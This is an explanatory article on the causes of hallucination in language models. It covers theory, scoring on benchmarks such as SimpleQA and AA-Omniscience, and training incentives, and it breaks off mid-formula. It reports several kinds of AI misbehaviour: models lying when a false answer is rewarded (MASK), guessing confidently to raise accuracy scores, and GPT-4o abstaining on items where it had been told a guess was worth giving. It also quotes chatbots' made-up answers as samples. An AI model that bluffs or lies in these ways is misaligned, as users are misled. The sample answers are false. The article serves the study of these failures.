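# Human and institutional causes of hallucination in deployed language models

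## What hallucination is and where the errors begin

Large language models are programs that generate text a small piece at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models and answer many questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods that read exactly like correct answers. People usually call these falsehoods hallucinations.

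In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and none searched the web (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although that name has no word beginning with B. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain uses these initials, but a reliable human assistant who had never heard of it would have admitted not knowing or asked where the letters came from.

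### Hallucination, copied error and lying

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposed to be based on. This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and a short story written on request, which is not presented as fact. If a model summarizing a document adds a sales figure that the document does not contain, that is a hallucination even if the figure turns out to be right.

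Sometimes the prompt alone is enough to show that a model has hallucinated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. They reported this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the 2026 article. Researchers call such an error an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the user's prompt. A wrong birthday is an extrinsic hallucination because one has to check the outside world or the training data to see the mistake.

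Models also repeat some of the conspiracy theories, popular misconceptions and plain slips in their training text. Copied and invented errors look the same to the reader, and the broad definition includes both if the model presents them as fact. But correcting the source would fix a copied error, whereas an invented expansion of PGGB has no source to correct. Copying also cannot explain every error, because in the statistical argument below, a model produces false output even when its training text contains no falsehoods.

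Lying is different from hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when it isn't being pushed towards another. The test asks about a fact neutrally, asks again in a situation that rewards a false answer, and compares the replies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty would have moved together if lying and being mistaken were the same failing. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, defining hallucination as the chance of a false answer to a plain question and lying as the chance of one when the model has an incentive to mislead. The three chatbots had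 no such incentive when asked about PGGB, so their errors fit the definition of hallucination.

Instead of hallucinating, a model can often abstain by declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for more information. Models do not reliably abstain even when a prompt invites them to. The 2025 preprint describes a prompt asking DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

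Calibration, finally, is agreement between stated or implied confidence and how often one is right. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much about a particular day's weather by announcing the long-run average chance of rain every morning, but those forecasts would be nearly useless.

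### From raw text to a product

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that actually comes next. Nothing in this process marks a sentence as true or false. The result, called a base model, is a very good autocomplete system.

Later training turns the autocomplete system into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that human or automated judges prefer. This training reduces many errors, including some copied from the model's training text, and can change how often the model declines to answer.

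Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages for the model to use in its answer. It supplies facts the model lacks. It helps less when the search finds nothing useful or when the model has miscounted something.

A deployed system consists of the model, its search tools, settings, interface and users, and the organisation that relies on its output. A false statement that begins in pretraining has to pass through all these layers before it can hurt anybody.

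### Why fluent text contains false facts

The statistical argument compares writing valid sentences with recognising them. A program that reliably writes valid sentences must give them high probabilities and invalid ones low probabilities, and anyone could use those probabilities to judge whether a given sentence is valid. Writing valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it, so a program must make errors in its writing wherever valid sentences can't be reliably told from invalid ones.

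Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into errors, $E$, and valid texts, $V$, which contain $|E|$ and $|V|$ texts respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which they assume assigns no probability to errors. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that it generates a text in $E$.

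Now set up a judging test. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. The model serves as judge in a mechanical way: a text passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and fails otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of the test that this judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then

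$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold $1/|E|$ and the share of real training text that does.

In the proof, the judge's mistakes above the threshold are errors that it accepts. Each has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, because the errors divide half the test equally. The model generates each of these errors with probability greater than $1/|E|$, so each weighs at least twice as much in the model's output as in the test. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects, and twice their weight in the test equals the share of real text below the threshold. The model puts the same share of its own output there, to within $\delta$. Valid texts can account for only a little of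 that output, since there are at most $|V|$ of them with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest is error.

A hypothetical example with one birthday illustrates the terms. Suppose the date never appeared in the training sample and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One statement is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every error but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

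If "I don't know" counts as a valid text, a model that outputs nothing else has an error rate of zero. The inequality still holds because all of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the real text is, so $\delta$ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors, but its output then no longer resembles the text it learned from.

Pretraining tends to reduce $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, one could lower the quantity that pretraining minimises by scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold texts up or down by a common factor. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it during training. Base models should therefore end up with a small $\delta$, and so with errors wherever validity is hard to judge. OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the preprint, fit this prediction, showing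 that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

The theorem holds for any model, but it forces errors only when $\delta$ is small, as it is in a calibrated pretrained model. Later training can break the model's match with the training text, and it should do so to reduce false statements. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday has a large $\delta$ but no misplaced confidence, so miscalibration in this narrow sense is not a defect. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model makes false statements, but not why a company's finished product still makes them.

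### Facts that appear only once

Facts are hard for a language model to judge when they follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, illustrates this with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled pictures, but it can't learn to predict the animals' birthdays from the same pictures, because nothing in them bears on the date. Spelling and grammar also follow patterns that a model can learn. One-off details such as birthdays don't, so the model depends on whether the particular fact was in its training data.

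For facts of this kind there is a sharper result, which extends earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala from 2024. Let the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With $N$ training examples, and $\min|E_c|$ for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question $c$ allows, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

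$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta .$$

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Two correction terms lower this bound. One subtracts roughly half a percentage point, given 364 wrong dates per person. The other subtracts another half point when there are a billion training examples but nearly twelve points when there are a million, so the 20% figure is a close approximation only for very large training sets.

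The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that is absent from that text. If one training example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the remaining examples exactly when it occurred once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The 20% of answers that are wrong need not concern any of the 20% of facts seen once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has met, even once, and guesses only about the rest. Its error rate is still almost exactly the singleton rate.

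Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text does not solve this either. A calibrated model declines a given question as often as people do in its training text, and that rate depends on people's habits and is unrelated to whether the model has the answer.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records at a time and varying how many records appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The slope is half what the bare rule would suggest, but miscalibration also rose with the once-seen share, and miscalibration lowers the bound. They then fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-Small, hallucination fell by about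 40% and accuracy did not drop below its level just before the repetition began, though ordinary training would have improved accuracy a little more. In two GPT-2 models, hallucination fell by 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. The models were small and the facts tidy, but the experiments varied the cause directly, which makes them better evidence than a correlation across commercial products would be.

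Repetition was used to make those models miscalibrated, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Their analysis focuses on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones. Under that assumption, any model that asserts unseen statements hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps asserting unseen statements. This suggests that repetition helped by shifting the models towards statements in their training data.

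This strong assumption fails wherever a rule connects the facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observation, and systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. For example, a model that can add does not need to have seen a particular sum before to work it out.

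Country capitals are arbitrary facts, yet models rarely get them wrong. Every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Models can still get capitals wrong for other reasons.

Fabricated references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, although few titles should appear only once in the training text. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other people's bibliographies, and the singleton rate ought to be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poorly fitting model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text would. Errors in counting letters have a similar explanation. Models receive DEEPSEEK in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K,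 which makes its letters hard to count, and a reasoning model that first spelled the word out got the count right. The explanation for references is plausible, but the paper only argues for it and does not test it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. In their formal setting, a function $f$ gives the one correct output for every input, and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from $f$ on some input. The proof uses Cantor's diagonal method. They list all the models, at all stages of training, down the side of a table and all possible inputs along the top. They then define $f$ to differ from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on down the diagonal. This $f$ is computable, but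 every model on the list gets at least one input wrong. A variation of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The theorem is correct, but its implications are easy to overstate. The proof defines the truth so that the models get it wrong, which is not how real facts such as birthdays are determined. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside, through a search engine or a database. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the same result but argues that the failures need not matter in practice, since infinitely many questions can still be a negligible share of the ones people ask.

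Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that combines a table of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI says more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the open question is how much a system can answer without making errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, analyzes this trade-off for yes-or-no questions. In a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computable system can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles.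 Imamura adds that this is a worst-case result and does not show how often real systems err.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. The model could invent a 15% tariff cut, or it could deny knowing anything about the talks, which would also be untrue. It could also report the talks and say that the outcome is unknown, which is accurate but, to many users, less satisfying than the invented tariff cut. Good abstention works claim by claim, because a system that only chooses between answering and refusing will withhold things it could have said.

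So a machine that must handle every possible question will inevitably get some wrong or leave some unanswered. This has little bearing on PGGB, because no theorem prevented those three chatbots from saying "I don't know".

### From a missing fact to harm

For a missing fact to do damage, four things have to happen. The model lacks the fact, it answers anyway, the answer is wrong, and nobody catches it. As a product of conditional probabilities:

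$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = P(\text{lacks}) \times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{lacks}) \times P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{lacks, answers}) \times P(\text{uncaught}\mid\text{lacks, answers, wrong})$$

The once-seen result bears on the first factor. The third depends mostly on how many plausible answers there are. A blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, while a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is wrong about half the time. The severity of an uncaught error is a separate matter that depends on what somebody does with it.

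Evidence for the second factor comes from inside the models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) just before they produced the first word of a reply, and compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to abstain. The difference between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models carried a signal that something was missing. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41%, depending on the model). Components in the earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later ones counteracted it too weakly. These percentages come from small models and particular test sets, and should not be applied to commercial chatbots. But the results show that answering anyway is a separate step from lacking the fact, and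 that developers could change it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is asked 1,000 questions and lacks the fact for 20% of them, or 200. It answers 60% of those, or 120. Of these answers, 90% are wrong, or 108, and users miss half of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 uncaught errors, or 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 5.4% of all questions. Halving any one factor halves the total if the others stay the same, but they may not. If the system answered only 30% of the questions it lacks the facts for, the total would fall to 27. If users also came to trust it more and missed 80% of its errors, the total would be about 43.

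The product leaves out errors about facts the model has stored, and there are many of these. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that leading ones such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in question. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning first, and 11–12% even with it. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors. These cases can be included by widening "lacks" to mean "cannot produce at that moment", but then the once-seen result no longer gives the size of the first factor. Otherwise they need a separate product, which starts with the chance that a model has stored a fact and still gets it wrong and ends, like the first, with whether anyone notices.

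## How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give no credit for saying "I don't know." Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and public leaderboards rank models by the results. The headline figure is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.

### When a guess is worth making

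Under this scoring, a wrong answer loses no points, so even a blind guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than an abstention because it is occasionally right. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. For every question, the grader accepts at least one response and never accepts an abstention. A model may be very unsure which response the grader will accept, but the probabilities cannot all be zero, so at least one answer has an expected score above the zero that an abstention always gets. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no answer to find and a wrong guess at those still loses no points.

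An error penalty changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% | at 80% | at 95% |
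|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, a model that is 80% sure should abstain. If it answered ten such questions, it would on average get eight right and two wrong, for a total of 8 − 18 = −10 points.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t = L/(1+L)$, then subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the same scores as the penalty version, so the best choice is the same. Partial credit is easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, answering is better than abstaining only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

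Some exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers, but often too few to discourage much guessing. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the threshold at 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. The rule also assumes that the test-taker knows $p$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models with a rescaled version of this rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right.

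### What popular benchmarks count

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how four influential leaderboards score abstentions. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Counting shared tests once, the four leaderboards contain ten tests, and nine of them give no credit for "I don't know".

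The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination. Automated graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

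Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though its user would get only false answers.

The survey is small and covers leaderboards chosen for their influence, so it is better evidence about the scores that attract attention than about tests in general. HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, and some reward abstention. One bias test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But that test is on a separate safety leaderboard.

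SimpleQA shows how a test can record abstentions and still reward guessing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company hired people to write 4,326 short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer that does not change over time. Most of the questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so the test is deliberately hard and is a poor measure of how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible without attempting those it is unsure about. Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote only the accuracy figure, and cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 as an example.

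On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini, also a small model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave about twelve additional wrong answers for every additional right one compared with GPT-5-mini. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

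GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini because it abstained more often, not because it knew less. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about 9% of the answers it had previously withheld were right. Where a correct answer earns one point, guessing at that success rate raises the score only if each error loses less than about a tenth of a point.

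### A method that accuracy scores discourage

If accuracy favours the model that guesses, it should also make methods for reducing hallucination look bad. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the models' default settings. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so the exact version is unclear.)

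The method is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, then receives the question with both answers and judges whether they agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. A model will usually repeat a fact it has stored, but its guesses vary. DeepSeek, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning scoring (a "closed rubric"), then told the model what correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth (an "open rubric"). Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtracting the score at a penalty of 1 from accuracy.

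| Model | Closed rubric: accuracy | Closed rubric: share wrong | Open rubric: score at $L=0$ | Open rubric: score at $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

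The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy in all four, because it discarded some right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points in this setting come from a second attempt at the question, and don't measure whether abstaining helps.

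Penalizing wrong answers and announcing the penalty have separate effects. When the closed-rubric answers are rescored with a penalty of 1 that the models were not told about, the results already favour the check, which raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A hidden penalty would therefore be enough to make a developer adopt the check. Announcing the penalty also lets the model adjust its behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 at a penalty of 1 when it was not told the scoring and 0.22 when it was. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted the other way, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess.

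None of the models adjusted enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt had told the model to answer only when its chance of being right was above that level. A model that knew its chances and followed the rule would expect a score of at least zero. These models either overestimated their chances or didn't follow the rule, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

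Other experiments suggest that acting on a threshold is a separate difficulty. The four models did at least abstain more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) is more critical, describing frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several related results, which include excessive caution as well. In one experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the items when the threshold was only 10%, low enough that even a weak guess is worth giving. In another, models made better choices when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Telling a model to abstain when unsure can also change its behaviour more than the size of the penalty does. An open rubric is therefore a good way to measure whether a model can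 respond to stakes, but stating a threshold in the prompt does not reliably make it do so.

### AA-Omniscience and the current leaders

The best-known test with an error penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer without search tools. The prompt includes an instruction to be clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. It omits the size of the penalty, so it is only partly an open rubric.

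A grading model sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$, here a count and not a probability), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). Three figures follow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{AA hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The paper's net score, the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. The AA hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer, and it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false.

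Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the difference. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, gives it 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest setting, the best result on both measures. The 12-point gap implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The model did not answer 21 of those 100 correctly, so its AA hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding in the published figures). Yet only 13% of the 91 answers that were clearly right or wrong were wrong.

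Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest AA hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%. A model can get a low rate without knowing much by declining nearly every question. Small models may even have an advantage here because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

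Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and gets 4% of the rest, or two questions, wrong. At a penalty of 1, it trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 48 to 67. At a penalty of 3 it is just ahead, by 44 to 43, and at 9 it leads by 32 to −29. These scores assume that neither model changes its answers when the penalty changes. The more knowledgeable model may suit users who can easily check its answers, while others may prefer the more cautious one.

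Scores have risen a great deal since the test began. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have placed fourth. As one remedy, they suggest reducing the penalty to half a point, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to a third. However, no model came close to declining every question, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of them. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so comparisons across the two versions are rough. The questions are all in English, and GPT-5 helped write them, which may favour related models.

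### Do the scores shape the models?

Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations contribute to hallucination through selection. Developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and companies use them to decide which models to release. The effect is indirect, because a score is computed after a model has answered and cannot itself make that answer false. In OpenAI's announcement of their work, they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

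Suppose a team tries training data that teaches a model to decline obscure questions, and errors fall by 20 points while accuracy falls by 5. If the team compares versions by accuracy, it will keep the old data, even if nobody on the team wants a model that bluffs. The same can happen when the company picks a version to release or when customers pick a model from a leaderboard. Reinforcement learning can also train a model for accuracy directly, by rewarding correct answers.

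The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the incentive. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers optimise scores throughout development, but do not measure whether they do. Their experiment shows how a comparison by accuracy would turn out, but not that any company made such a comparison and dropped a useful method as a result. Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the surveyed tests when they release models, so they evidently care about them. Settling the question would require internal records of which versions companies rejected and why. Three of the article's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They are well placed to know how developers choose between versions, but OpenAI has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on tests the whole industry shares.

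One reason for doubt is that models differ so much. All the major developers face the same leaderboards, yet in November 2025 GPT-5 had an AA hallucination rate of 81% at its high setting and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26%. Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy of 39% but had a hallucination rate of 64%. Rates among leading models now range from 4% to more than 50%. If leaderboards determined behaviour, the rates would vary much less. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that they do. They argue that effective methods exist and that accuracy scoring discourages companies from adopting them, which means a company can still adopt them anyway. That is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the thesis. If some companies can resist the pressure almost completely, it cannot be the main reason others don't, and the companies' own priorities must account for much of the difference.

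The other doubt is that tests that penalize wrong answers already exist and are no longer obscure. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, one of the more prominent rankings of models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index added AA-Omniscience and removed MMLU-Pro, a test in the 2025 survey that gives no credit for abstaining. Outside the index, the company also runs a test of legal work in which a single material hallucination reduces the credit for a task to zero.

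Kalai and colleagues argue that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing, so the main tests themselves have to change. Artificial Analysis' index partly supports this. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low AA hallucination rate. Much of the remaining 85% rewards only correct answers or completed tasks. That matters less for programming, where running the code can expose a bad attempt. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis post that launched the test, argues that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding, but that nobody should make up a fact.

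Within the 15%, the test discourages guessing more strongly than the weights suggest. For a model that misses half the questions and answers half of those wrongly, the two components together act like a penalty of about 2 points for a wrong answer, against 1 point gained for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 67%. The formula can also lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned one abstention per 100 questions into a correct answer, its contribution from this test would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 index points. The same 12 errors would then be a share of 20 missed questions instead of 21, and the resulting rise in the AA hallucination rate would outweigh the gain from the extra right answer.

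The falling hallucination rate of Google's models is a hint that such scores can influence developers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Those figures put its AA hallucination rate between 80% and 90%. The rate was 38 points lower for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It is now down to 4% for the Gemini 4 models. Google could have been responding to a public hallucination score, but it could also have been responding to customer complaints, or have found a better training method for unrelated reasons.

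### When nobody states the stakes

A more practical objection to open rubrics is that hardly anyone tells a chatbot it will lose three points for a wrong answer. A model could learn to admit uncertainty whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which don't state the penalty for an error, are closer to real use. They also accept that a closed test with suitable scores could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, a skill users need. Making up the meaning of an acronym does little damage, while overstating the capacity of a lift could get somebody hurt. But test designers would have to agree on how heavily to penalize each error, and OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Stating the penalty avoids that dispute,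 because the designer only has to announce a number, even an arbitrary one.

Their other reply compares models with students, who guess in exams but are more careful elsewhere because they know which situation they are in. Models evaluated only on accuracy tests are, in the article's phrase, "always in exam mode". GPT-5-mini shows that a model can make the distinction, since it abstained on most SimpleQA questions by default but guessed at nearly all of them when told to. But its caution came from its training, not from an open rubric. The experiment involved changing prompts and scores, not training models, so it leaves open whether developers who selected models on open rubrics would get more careful answers when the user states no penalty.

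## How training rewards confident answers

To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers have it answer many questions, score the answers, and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from people's preferences, while for questions with a known answer, a program can check whether the reply is right. Both kinds of reward can be higher for a confident false answer than for an honest "I don't know".

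### From raters' choices to a model's habits

In preference training, a person (or another model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a number, $r$. They fit the numbers so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

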